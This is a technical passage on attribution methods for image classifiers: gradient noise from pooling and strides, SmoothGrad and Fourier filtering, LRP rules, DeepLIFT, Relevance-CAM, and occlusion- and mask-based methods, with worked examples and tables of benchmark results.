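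Shattering refers to abrupt changes in the gradient from one input to another, but it also makes a single map noisy. In a convolutional network that treats all locations alike, if the image moves one step to the left, each location takes on the derivative that its right-hand neighbour had before. So if small shifts of the image abruptly change the gradient at a given location, neighbouring cells of the map must differ abruptly too.

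Noise may also be a reason why Grad-CAM fails at early layers, besides its use of one weight per channel. When Grad-CAM averages thousands of nearly unrelated derivatives to get a weight, they mostly cancel, and the small value left may depend more on chance than on the class. For this reason, Relevance-CAM replaces these weights with scores from a decomposition method.

### A checkerboard from pooling and strides

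Max-pooling adds noise with a regular pattern. It passes the gradient to only one unit per block, leaving a checkerboard that can degrade even maps from late layers. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele found a checkerboard in gradient maps from the last convolutional layer of VGG-11, which feeds into a max-pooling layer. ResNet-18 has no checkerboard there because it uses CAM's simple head, which makes all the derivatives within a channel equal.

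Many networks reduce the height and width of their channels with strided convolutions, which move the filter two units at a time instead of one. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect on the gradient with a 2 × 2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. At a stride of 2, the filter's positions do not overlap, so each input unit is multiplied by exactly one weight. If the output is the sum of all the results, the derivative for every image is −1 at every second unit of every second row and 1 everywhere else. A 3 × 3 filter with a stride of 2 also produces an uneven gradient, but for a different reason: some input units contribute to one result, others to two and others to four.

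In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured such patterns by decomposing gradients into waves of different frequencies. High frequencies correspond to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In ResNet-50, the high-frequency share of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet-50 behaved similarly, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling made a clear difference. The results for VGG-16 followed the same pattern. This part of the noise therefore comes largely from the architecture rather than from what the network has learned.

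Herdt and colleagues tried to remove the stride pattern at its source. Their simplest fix changes only the backward pass, so the network's predictions stay the same. At each strided convolution except the first, it averages the gradient with three copies of itself, shifted by one unit vertically, horizontally and in both directions, and passes on the result. In the example, every unit then receives (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, which removes the checkerboard. However, the scores are no longer the network's derivatives.

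A second fix does the same averaging in the forward pass, so it gives the true gradient of a changed network. The third replaces each strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and a bilinear downsampling step between them, and this replacement is trained to imitate the original.

Herdt and colleagues measured noise by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring cells. They also used insertion and deletion tests, as Qiu and colleagues did. Insertion restores pixels to a blurred image in order of importance, and deletion removes them in that order. The table gives the average change in total variation for gradient maps over four networks, and average insertion and deletion results for DeepLIFT maps at hidden layers of the ImageNet networks.

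| Fix | Total variation | ResNet-34 accuracy | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.3% | – | – |
| Trained replacement | −12.6% | 73.1% | 2.1% better | 11.8% worse |
| Backward pass only | −19.5% | 73.3% | 0.8% better | 16.2% worse |
| Forward pass | −21.8% | 53.3% | 7.0% worse | 44.2% worse |

All three fixes made the maps smoother but the deletion results worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network depends on some pixels more than on their neighbours, because the strides give them more weight. If so, part of the checkerboard is accurate information about the network.

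### A fault of the map or a property of the network

Pixels scattered seemingly at random may really be central to the network's decision, or the raw gradient may be a poor measure of importance. *SmoothGrad* (2017) considers both possibilities, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as open.

The gradient accurately describes the effect of very small changes, but importance usually concerns larger ones, such as removing an ear or a wheel. For these, a local slope can be as misleading as in the sine wave example.

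To test how much the gradient's high frequencies matter, Muzellec and colleagues perturbed images and predicted the change in the output, first with the full gradient and then with its high frequencies removed. The errors were almost the same, and both were smaller than with a gradient of zero or with shuffled values. The researchers conclude that the high frequencies carry no information and count as noise.

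That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends on the perturbation. If we split the gradient into a smooth part s and a high-frequency part r, then add εr to the image for some tiny positive ε, the logit rises by ε · ‖r‖², where ‖r‖² is the sum of r's squared entries. The smooth part alone predicts no change. Someone would have to construct such a perturbation deliberately, so r matters little for explaining an ordinary photograph, but it matters a great deal for finding which tiny changes could alter the network's prediction.

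*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes smoothing methods as explaining a smoother surrogate instead of the network, and measures an explanation's loss of faithfulness by the gap between the surrogate and the network. So although a smoother map is easier to read, it may describe the original network less accurately.

### Averaging over noisy copies

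SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, computes a gradient map for each, and averages the maps:

SG(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ),

where each εᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the inventors of the method got the sharpest maps with σ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values.

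With enough copies, the average gradient is the exact gradient of another function, whose value at x is the average of f over noisy versions of x. In the sine example, noise with σ = 0.01 removes practically all of the swing and leaves a derivative of 1, while σ = 0.001 still leaves 61% of the swing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this relation fails if the software averages the absolute values of the gradients. The scores also usually lack completeness.

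For a hidden layer, the noise can be added to the layer's activations or to the input image. Adding it to the activations smooths only g, the part of the network above that layer. If it is added to the image, it also changes the activations that the lower layers produce, so the result depends on those layers as well as on g.

Averaging reduces noise that differs between copies. The maximum in a max-pooling block may fall on a different unit in each copy, so averaging spreads the gradient over several units. The pattern from a strided convolution stays in the same place, so averaging cannot cancel it.

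In Muzellec and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, SmoothGrad raised the plain gradient's faithfulness score (the insertion score minus the deletion score) from 0.18 to 0.23, but the time for 100 images rose from 0.8 to 47 seconds. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for ViT-B/16, a transformer rather than a convolutional network. With 50 noisy copies of each image, a localization score rose from 0.41 to 0.52 and the time per image from 0.02 to 1.12 seconds.

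Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptGrad*, trace some of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to added noise that pushes pixel values outside their valid range. With σ at 20% of the range, a mid-grey pixel leaves the range in about 1% of the noisy copies, but a black or white pixel does so in half of them. Their method adapts the sampling to keep more values within the range.

### Averaging without the copies

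Recent methods need less computation to find the average because they smooth the ReLUs, which cause the jumps. If a ReLU's input has Gaussian noise, the ReLU's average derivative is the probability that the noisy input is positive. A standard formula gives this probability without sampling.

In the earlier example of a backward pass, the ReLU inputs were (2, −1, 3) and the arriving signals were (−4, 5, 6). With noise of standard deviation 1 on the inputs, the probabilities that the three ReLUs are on are 0.98, 0.16 and 1.00. On average, the ReLUs pass back about (−3.9, 0.8, 6.0) instead of (−4, 0, 6), and the derivative at the middle unit of the layer below changes from 10 to 11.5. The second ReLU is off without noise, but a modest change in its input would turn it on, so it now contributes a little to the derivative.

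In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) introduce SmoothDiff, which splits SmoothGrad's average into separate averages across the network and smooths only the nonlinear steps. They report that it is more than 100 times faster than SmoothGrad. This split is generally an approximation, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the factors are uncorrelated, and ReLUs in successive layers often switch together.

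*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also uses a formula to soften the on-off decision and shows that users can combine this with SmoothGrad. In *Playing the Network Backward*, adding a softened ReLU rule to a decomposition method raised the time per image on ViT-B/16 from 0.10 to 0.17 seconds, compared with 1.12 seconds for SmoothGrad.

### Blurring a finished map

Rao and colleagues average over nearby locations in one finished map, so they need no further runs of the network, unlike SmoothGrad, which averages over nearby images. They slide a Gaussian window K pixels wide, with a standard deviation of K/4, over a map of signed scores and replace each score with the weighted average around it. Positive and negative scores in the same neighbourhood then largely cancel, leaving their net contribution. For example, four neighbouring pixels with scores of 5, −4, 3 and −2 look like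 noise individually, but together they add 2 to the logit.

Rao and colleagues tested this on images assembled from four photographs, scoring each method by the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of the explained class. On VGG-19, integrated gradients at the input, smoothed with K = 257, localized better than Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, although Grad-CAM there explains only the head. Smoothing also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' localization scores from 0.3 to 0.78, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same images, though their maps may still differ.

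But heavy blurring helps a map pass this test. Each assembled image is 448 pixels wide and each photograph in it is 224, so a 257-pixel window is wider than a whole photograph. A map can pass by highlighting the correct quarter of the image, even if it has lost the fine detail that would justify tracing gradients back to the pixels.

### Batch normalization and the sign of a contribution

Smoothing gradient × activation at the input helped on VGG-19 but not on the ResNets. The table gives results for two smaller networks from Rao and colleagues' earlier paper. Each number is the rank correlation between a method's localization scores at the input and Grad-CAM's scores at the last layer.

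| Smoothed method | Network | No smoothing | K = 17 | K = 65 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | VGG-11 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × activation | VGG-11 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × activation | ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Rao and colleagues suspect batch normalization, which the ResNets have and these VGG networks do not. If a unit has the value 3 and the next filter multiplies it by 2, the unit contributes 6 without normalization. If its channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, normalization turns the 3 into −2, so the contribution becomes −4 and the difference of 10 moves into a constant. They hypothesize that this makes the signs of contributions close to random, and that the biases in the normalization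 layers hold the information on whether a feature counts for or against the class. Gradient × activation leaves biases out, so blurring its map cannot recover that information.

To test this, they repeated the experiment on a VGG-19 with batch normalization. Wider windows again brought no systematic improvement. Since the rest of the architecture is the same, this is good evidence that normalization causes the failure, but it doesn't show that random signs are the reason. In the usual order of layers, a ReLU follows the normalization, so the next filter never receives a negative input. The hypothesis's claim about biases is more convincing. It may also explain why smoothing still helps integrated gradients on ResNet-18, since those scores add up to the full change in the output, including bias effects that depend on which ReLUs are on.

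### Filtering out high frequencies

Muzellec and colleagues developed FORGrad, which filters the gradient before an attribution method uses it. It converts the gradient into frequencies with a Fourier transform, deletes those above a cutoff, and converts the rest back. For each combination of network and attribution method, they chose the cutoff that gave the highest faithfulness score on 1,280 ImageNet images, then tested it on 1,280 others. The table shows the results on ResNet-50.

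| Method | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Seconds per 100 images, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 41 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 48 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 7 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41 |

For comparison, Grad-CAM scored 0.31, and RISE, a perturbation method that masks random parts of the image, scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds. A filtered plain gradient therefore comes close to Grad-CAM with little computation. Filtering improved SmoothGrad the most, which fits the idea that averaging over noisy copies leaves fixed patterns in place. It did not improve VarGrad, which maps the variance of the gradients over noisy copies instead of their mean.

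The improvement comes partly from the tuning, because Muzellec and colleagues chose the cutoff with the same measure they used to judge the result. A second measure, which correlates the scores of random groups of pixels with the effect of removing them, hardly changed, going from 0.40 to 0.39 for the gradient and from 0.45 to 0.44 for SmoothGrad. They attribute this to a bias in the measure, since random maps score higher on it when they contain more high frequencies. That bias is a reason to distrust the second measure, but the lack of improvement still doesn't support filtering.

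Filtering also removes detail. For gradient × activation, the best cutoff was 10 on a scale where 224 means no filtering. At that cutoff, a pixel map is roughly as coarse as one from a late convolutional layer.

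## Decomposition methods: redistributing the score layer by layer

Decomposition methods redistribute the logit layer by layer, whereas smoothing and filtering are meant to correct the gradient. FG-CAM, whose maps stayed stable at the early layers of VGG-16, uses decomposition below the last convolutional layer.

Most decomposition methods build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions* (2015). LRP assigns each unit a relevance, which is its share of the logit. *What is relevant in a text document?* formulates the method so that the relevances in every layer, including intermediate ones, add up to the logit. For example, if the logit for "tiger cat" is 11, the relevances should total 11 in both the first and last convolutional layers.

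### The rules on a single unit

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 to pass down. Two units below it have values 1 and 2 and connect to it with weights 3 and −1, so they contribute 3 and −2 to its sum of 1. The rules differ in how they turn these contributions into shares of the relevance.

Write cᵢ for the contribution of unit i, cᵢ⁺ for its positive part and cᵢ⁻ for the size of its negative part. The shares are

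epsilon rule: cᵢ / (Σc + ε · sign(Σc))
gamma rule: (cᵢ + γ·cᵢ⁺) / Σ(c + γ·c⁺)
alpha-beta rule: α · cᵢ⁺/Σc⁺ − β · cᵢ⁻/Σc⁻, with α − β = 1
z-plus rule: cᵢ⁺ / Σc⁺

Each share is multiplied by the relevance of the unit above. A unit that connects to several units above adds up what it receives from them.

| Rule | Unit with value 1 | Unit with value 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, ε close to 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
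| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Z-plus | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ε prevents division by a sum close to zero, but a large ε absorbs part of the relevance. The gamma rule boosts positive contributions before dividing. As γ grows, the gamma rule approaches the z-plus rule, which drops negative contributions.

We can't use ablation to decide which rule is right. If a ReLU follows the sum, removing the first unit lowers the output from 1 to 0, which matches its z-plus score of 1. Removing the second unit raises the output from 1 to 3, which matches its epsilon score of −2. No rule in the table matches both results. All but one of the rules preserve the total, but conservation doesn't determine how to divide it between the units.

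### When LRP equals gradient × activation

The derivatives of the sum with respect to the two units are 3 and −1. Multiplying them by the units' values gives 3 and −2, the same results as the epsilon rule gives when ε is close to 0. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods also agree for whole networks under certain conditions.

The proof goes down one layer at a time. Let unit j have the sum zⱼ, the value aⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ) and the derivative dⱼ, and suppose its relevance is aⱼ · dⱼ. This is true at the top, where the relevance is the logit and the derivative is 1. The epsilon rule then gives unit i in the layer below

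Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ·dⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · dⱼ.

For a ReLU, aⱼ/zⱼ equals the derivative, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The last sum is therefore the derivative of the logit with respect to aᵢ, and the relevance is gradient × activation. The same step applies to the next layer down.

The equality holds only if all nonlinearities are ReLUs, each zⱼ in the denominator includes the bias, and ε is negligible. Part of the relevance then goes to the biases, as it does for gradient × activation.

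In a network such as VGG-16, an epsilon map at an intermediate layer thus has the same strengths and faults as gradient × activation, including its noise and its errors at max-pooling. Agreement between the two maps therefore does not confirm either one.

With other nonlinearities, the two methods can differ greatly. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when its input is close to zero, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ is about 50, while the slope is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule then concentrates its scores on a few features and gives no meaningful map.

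### DeepLIFT and differences from a reference

For a ReLU, aⱼ/zⱼ is also the average slope between 0 and zⱼ. DeepLIFT, which *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes in full, measures the average slope from a reference instead. It runs the network on a baseline image, records every unit's value, and works with the differences Δ between the two runs. Its Rescale rule replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity with

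m = Δa / Δz,

the change in its output divided by the change in its input. These multipliers pass backwards through the layers just as derivatives do. A unit's score is its multiplier times its own difference from the reference, and the scores in a layer add up to the change in the logit.

The paper's example of saturation has two inputs i₁ and i₂, a hidden unit h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂) and the output y = 1 − h. At the reference both inputs are 0, so h is 1 and y is 0. If both inputs rise to 1, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. Its derivative is then 0, so gradient × activation gives both inputs a score of 0. The multiplier instead divides the ReLU's change in output by its change in input, which gives (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. Each input therefore scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the whole change in y.

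Using differences from a reference also avoids sudden jumps at a threshold. For y = max(0, x − 10), when x rises from 9.99 to 10.01, the output and the Rescale score both rise from 0 to 0.01. The gradient × activation score of x jumps from 0 to 10.01, with −10 assigned to the bias.

The Rescale rule can still hide inputs that cancel. Suppose a ReLU with a reference of 0 receives the contributions 3 and −4. Its output is 0 in both runs, so the multiplier is 0 and neither contribution gets any score. DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative parts separately. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, the rule averages the positive part's effect before and after the negative part is added. The 3 raises the output by 3 without the −4 and by 0 with it, so the positive part scores 1.5. By the same reasoning, the negative part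 scores −1.5, and the total is still 0.

For the contributions 3 and −2 in the earlier example, RevealCancel gives 2 and −1, whereas Rescale gives 3 and −2. *ISeeU* (2019) identifies the RevealCancel scores as Shapley values, which in cooperative game theory average a player's effect over every order in which the players could join. Each RevealCancel score falls between the effect of removing that contribution first and the effect of removing it last.

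This helps explain why DeepLIFT predicted the effects of ablations on handwritten digits better than conductance did. Shrikumar and colleagues used the default settings, which apply Rescale to the convolutional layers and RevealCancel to the fully connected ones. Rescale alone had almost no advantage, so the improvement came from treating positive and negative contributions separately in the fully connected layers.

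Ancona and colleagues regard Rescale as a fast, one-step approximation of integrated gradients, and on most of their networks the two agreed closely. The approximation becomes poor when a network multiplies activations together, and Rescale no longer satisfies completeness. DeepLIFT and LRP can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, because their rules depend on how the layers are built.

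### Cleaner maps without negative contributions

Under the z-plus rule, every share lies between 0 and 1, so relevance can't grow or change sign as it passes to lower layers. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, prove that if the relevance at the output is 1, the relevances at every lower layer stay between 0 and 1 however large the network's weights are. The corresponding bound for the gradient is a product of the sizes of all the weight matrices the gradient passes through, so it can become very large with depth.

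They also measured stability on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they averaged the maps of 25 noisy copies, did the same with 25 fresh copies, and measured the distance between the two averages. The median distance was 447 times as large for the squared gradient as for z-plus. Most of this gap came from the scale of the values, since the ratio dropped to 2.2 when they rescaled the averaged maps to equal length. When they compared the squared gradient with the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1), which keeps negative contributions, the rescaled ratio was 1.0. With 100 copies, the two ratios were 3.1 and 1.3. Much of z-plus's stability seems to come from discarding negative contributions.

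These negative contributions do affect the output, however. When Ancona and colleagues removed the pixels with the most negative scores from a handwritten digit, the class score rose. In the example with two units, z-plus gives the second unit a score of 0, although removing that unit would triple the output.

Z-plus also makes it harder to tell classes apart. Suppose two hidden units have the values 1 and 4. Their weights are 2 and 1 for class A, and −1 and 1 for class B, so the logits are 6 and 3.

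| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to A | 2 | 4 |
| Contributions to B | −1 | 4 |
| Difference, with signs | 3 | 0 |
| Z-plus relevance for A | 2 | 4 |
| Z-plus relevance for B | 0 | 3 |
| Difference, z-plus | 2 | 1 |

The second unit adds equally to the scores of both classes, so it can't explain why A scored higher than B, but it gets the most relevance for either class. The same happens with any method that explains one logit at a time. With signed contributions, subtracting one class's relevance from the other's removes the second unit, but with z-plus some of its relevance remains.

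Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, use a similar toy network to explain why ordinary LRP explanations of "zebra" on VGG-16 also highlighted objects of other classes and parts of the background. They compare two remedies that change only the relevance at the output. Contrastive LRP starts with the logit at the target class and spreads an equal negative amount evenly over all the other classes. With 1,000 classes and a logit of 11, each other class starts with about −0.011. Iwana and colleagues' own method starts with the derivatives of the target's probability with respect to the logits, which are p_t(1 − p_t) for the target and −p_t·p_n for each other class n, so the most probable of the other classes get the most negative relevance.

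Their maps for "spider web" removed the spider almost completely. But the method did poorly when the object filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it, as did contrastive LRP. In both methods the starting relevances sum to zero, so the maps show how classes compare and no longer divide up the logit.

Another compromise is to use different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon rule to the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional ones. This preserves the signs of contributions in the fully connected layer, where the classes separate, and limits cancellation in the many convolutional layers below. Rao and colleagues found that LRP localizes well only with carefully chosen rules and parameters.

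### Excitation backpropagation

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) arrives at the z-plus rule differently, through a chain of random picks that starts at the class. At each step, the current unit picks one of the units below it, with probability proportional to that unit's activation times its weight. Units with negative weights are never picked. A unit's score is the probability that the chain passes through it. In the first example, the unit with the value 1 is always picked. The probabilities in each layer add up to the same total, so the pass can stop at any intermediate layer and produce a map there, as *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) notes.

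The method has the same difficulty with classes as z-plus, which its contrastive form is meant to reduce. This form sends down a second signal for "not this class", using the class's weights with their signs reversed, and subtracts it from the first. For the weights 3 and −1, the ordinary signal is (1, 0), the reversed one is (0, 1), and the difference is (1, −1). Units that score highly in both signals largely cancel out. The subtraction brings back the top layer's negative weights, but the layers below still follow the ordinary rule, which leaves theirs out. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative amounts mix at every layer, and according to *When Explanations Lie* (2019), this is why its backward pass does not converge.

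### Relevance as a channel weight

Stopping the backward pass of any of these methods at an intermediate layer gives one relevance value for each unit in that layer. As with gradients, summing these values over channels gives a spatial map, and summing them over positions gives a ranking of channels.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, use the channel totals to replace Grad-CAM's weights:

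w_k = Σᵤ R(k,u) and M(u) = Σ_k w_k · a(k,u),

where R(k,u) is the z-plus relevance of channel k at location u, with the contrastive start at the output. They tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet images by keeping the half of the pixels with the highest scores and measuring the average percentage drop in the class's probability. ResNet-50 has four groups of convolutional layers. The table shows the results after the second and the last of these, called layer 2 and layer 4, and after two pooling layers of a VGG-16 with batch normalization. Lower is better.

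| Method | ResNet-50, layer 2 | ResNet-50, layer 4 | VGG-16, third pooling | VGG-16, last pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 23.1 | 85.4 | 23.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 71.2 | 22.0 | 86.8 | 23.0 |
| Score-CAM | 56.6 | 21.9 | 76.1 | 21.2 |
| Relevance-CAM | 39.0 | 21.5 | 72.3 | 22.4 |

The choice of weights hardly matters at the last layer, but Relevance-CAM performs much better at layer 2 of ResNet-50. Its maps also overlapped more with the objects' bounding boxes at that layer, scoring 0.32 compared with 0.18 for Grad-CAM, where 1 is a perfect match.

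Lee and colleagues blame shattered gradients for Grad-CAM's failure. As evidence, they show that in layer 3 the gradient weights are noisy and similar in size for all channels, while the relevance weights single out a few. But Relevance-CAM changes two things at once. It replaces the gradient with relevance, and it stops averaging over places where the channel is inactive, because a unit with a value of zero has no relevance.

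The second change could matter a lot. A channel at layer 2 has 28 × 28 = 784 locations. Suppose it is active at 10 of them, where the derivative is 1, and the derivatives at the other 774 are 1 or −1 at random. The active locations add 10 to the total that Grad-CAM averages, and the inactive ones typically add or subtract about 28, so the weight can easily get the wrong sign. Multiplying each derivative by its activation before adding would remove the inactive locations from the total but keep the same noisy gradients at the active ones. XGrad-CAM's weights do this, apart from a scale factor for each channel. Lee and colleagues did not include XGrad-CAM, so their comparison can't separate the effect of noise from the effect of averaging.

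The VGG-16 results are also hard to explain mainly by shattered gradients. Relevance-CAM improved on Grad-CAM by 36 points on ResNet-50 but only 13 on VGG-16. Balduzzi and colleagues' analysis would suggest the opposite, because it found that gradients shatter faster in plain networks such as VGG-16 than in residual ones, so avoiding gradients should help more there. All four methods use one weight per channel, and all four did badly at VGG-16's third pooling layer. LayerCAM, which uses gradients but keeps a separate weight for each location, had a drop of only 27% at that layer in Qiu and colleagues' similar test. The single weight per channel is therefore probably the larger problem on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, better weights help a great deal even with that restriction, but it is unclear how much of Grad-CAM's trouble there comes from shattered gradients.

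Lee and colleagues conclude that even early layers of ResNet-50 contain class-specific features, because Relevance-CAM separates a zebra from an elephant at layer 1. They argue that channel weights could not separate the animals unless some channels responded to only one of them. That is true, but such a channel could be responding to stripes rather than to zebras as a class. In another photograph, the map for "magpie" includes the bar beside the bird at layers 1 and 2 but excludes it at later layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the network associates magpies with branches, but the early channels may simply respond to similar edges on the bird and the bar.

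### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward*, from May 2026, describes both gradients and the alpha-beta rule in terms of a game in which two players move a token from the output towards the image, one layer at a time. If the token reaches a unit whose ReLU is off, the game ends. Otherwise it moves to a unit in the layer below, and if it crosses a negative weight, the turn passes to the other player. A unit's score is the total weight of the routes that reach it on the first player's turn, minus the total weight of those that reach it on the second player's turn.

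In the version that produces the gradient, the token moves to each possible next unit with probability proportional to the absolute value of the connecting weight. For weights of 3 and −1, the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. Multiplying these by the sum of the absolute values, 4, and restoring the signs gives the correct derivatives, 3 and −1. In the version that produces the alpha-beta rule, the players choose in proportion to the contributions, separately for positive and negative ones. The parameters α and β weight the positive and negative routes, so α = 2 and β = 1 give 2 and −1, as in the table of rules. With β = 0, the second player drops out and the game becomes excitation backpropagation.

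The gradient determines the routes from the weights alone, while LRP uses the weights times the activations. At an intermediate layer, a unit's relevance is the logit times the net weight of the routes through that unit.

The framework also suggests new rules, including one that adds a temperature τ and raises each contribution to the power 1/τ before the players choose. A low temperature concentrates the map on the strongest routes. For example, two positive contributions of 3 and 1 receive 75% and 25% at τ = 1, but 90% and 10% at τ = 0.5.

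The paper compares the resulting methods on 565 ImageNet photographs in which the objects are outlined. In the table, "inside" is the share of the map's total absolute score that falls within the outline. "Removal" is the average logit as the most important 20% of pixels are removed, so lower is better. For methods with adjustable settings, the researchers used the settings that localized best on 50 other photographs. The ordinary alpha-beta rule has fixed settings.

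| Method | VGG-16, inside | VGG-16, removal | ResNet-50, inside | ResNet-50, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.522 | 10.96 | 0.481 | 5.91 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 9.24 | 0.549 | 5.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 11.89 | 0.510 | 5.83 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.542 | 9.32 | 0.543 | 5.29 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.557 | 12.47 | 0.664 | 6.15 |
| LRP, epsilon | 0.613 | 8.61 | 0.603 | 5.14 |
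| LRP, gamma | 0.601 | 10.07 | 0.711 | 4.53 |
| LRP, alpha-beta | 0.619 | 9.49 | 0.693 | 4.71 |
| Alpha-beta with adjusted game | 0.685 | 9.64 | 0.719 | 4.70 |

The LRP rules beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on both measures and both networks. SmoothGrad closes much of the gap in the removal test, and on VGG-16 it does better than the gamma and alpha-beta rules. The epsilon rule's results do not carry over to gradient × activation, because the value used here, ε = 0.5, is not negligible. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients differ clearly in the removal test, so the close agreement Ancona and colleagues found between them does not hold on these networks.

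The adjusted game puts the most score inside the objects, but its lead should be treated with some caution. The researchers tried 544 settings for it on each network, compared with 30 for the gamma rule and one for the gradient. On ResNet-50 it is ahead of the gamma rule by only 0.008, and it does worse than that rule in the removal test. On VGG-16, where the chosen temperature was 0.3, adding a little noise to the image changed its maps more than twice as much as those of the ordinary alpha-beta rule. In the pointing game, Grad-CAM had a higher hit rate than the adjusted game on both networks (83% against 74% on VGG-16, and 87% against 76% on ResNet-50). However, Grad-CAM explains only the layers after the last convolution, while the other methods in the table trace the decision back to the pixels.

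## Perturbation methods: changing the image or the layer and watching the output

Perturbation methods change part of the image or layer and measure the effect on the output directly, unlike gradient and decomposition methods. Most use no derivatives, so shattered gradients don't affect them. Their scores do depend on which parts are removed, what replaces them, and how many are changed at once.

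### Covering parts of the image

In the occlusion test, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A position matters if covering it lowers the probability. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

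They also recorded the total activation of the channel in the last convolutional layer that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. In a picture of a car, this channel responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. A strong response from a channel is therefore weak evidence that the classification depended on that channel.

Occlusion also works inside the network. Rao and colleagues moved a 16-pixel square across the image 8 pixels at a time and a 5 × 5-unit window across inner layers 2 units at a time. Occluding an inner layer requires rerunning only the layers above it.

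Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many parts of the image at once, at random. Their method switches each cell of a 7 × 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid to a smooth mask slightly bigger than the image, and crops it at a random offset. It then multiplies the image by the mask and records the class probability. After N masks, the score of pixel u is

S(u) = Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(u) / (N · E[M(u)]),

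where Mᵢ is the i-th mask, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and E[M(u)] is the mask's average value at u. If we ignore the masks' soft edges, this is the average prediction when pixel u remains visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.

A pixel without influence therefore scores the average prediction over all masks, not zero. Each pixel is visible half the time, so this average lies midway between the average with the pixel visible and the average with it hidden. Doubling the difference between a pixel's score S(u) and the overall average gives the mean effect of removing u while random other parts of the image are also hidden.

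In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, perhaps because the training data contained few black ones.

The random masks also add noise, because pixels that happen to share masks with the object receive some of its credit. With 4,000 masks, each pixel is visible in about 2,000. If the class probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 across masks, the random error in each score is about 0.2/√2000 = 0.0045, and halving it takes 16,000 masks. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks and found that RISE localized poorly at every layer.

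### Channels as targets and channels as masks

Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM build their maps as Grad-CAM does, from a weighted sum of channels followed by a ReLU, but they get the weights by running the network again. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, set one channel of the layer to zero at a time. If z is the original class score and z_k the score without channel k, the weight is

w_k = (z − z_k) / z,

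as *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives the formula. A channel whose removal lowers a logit from 11 to 9.9 gets a weight of 0.1.

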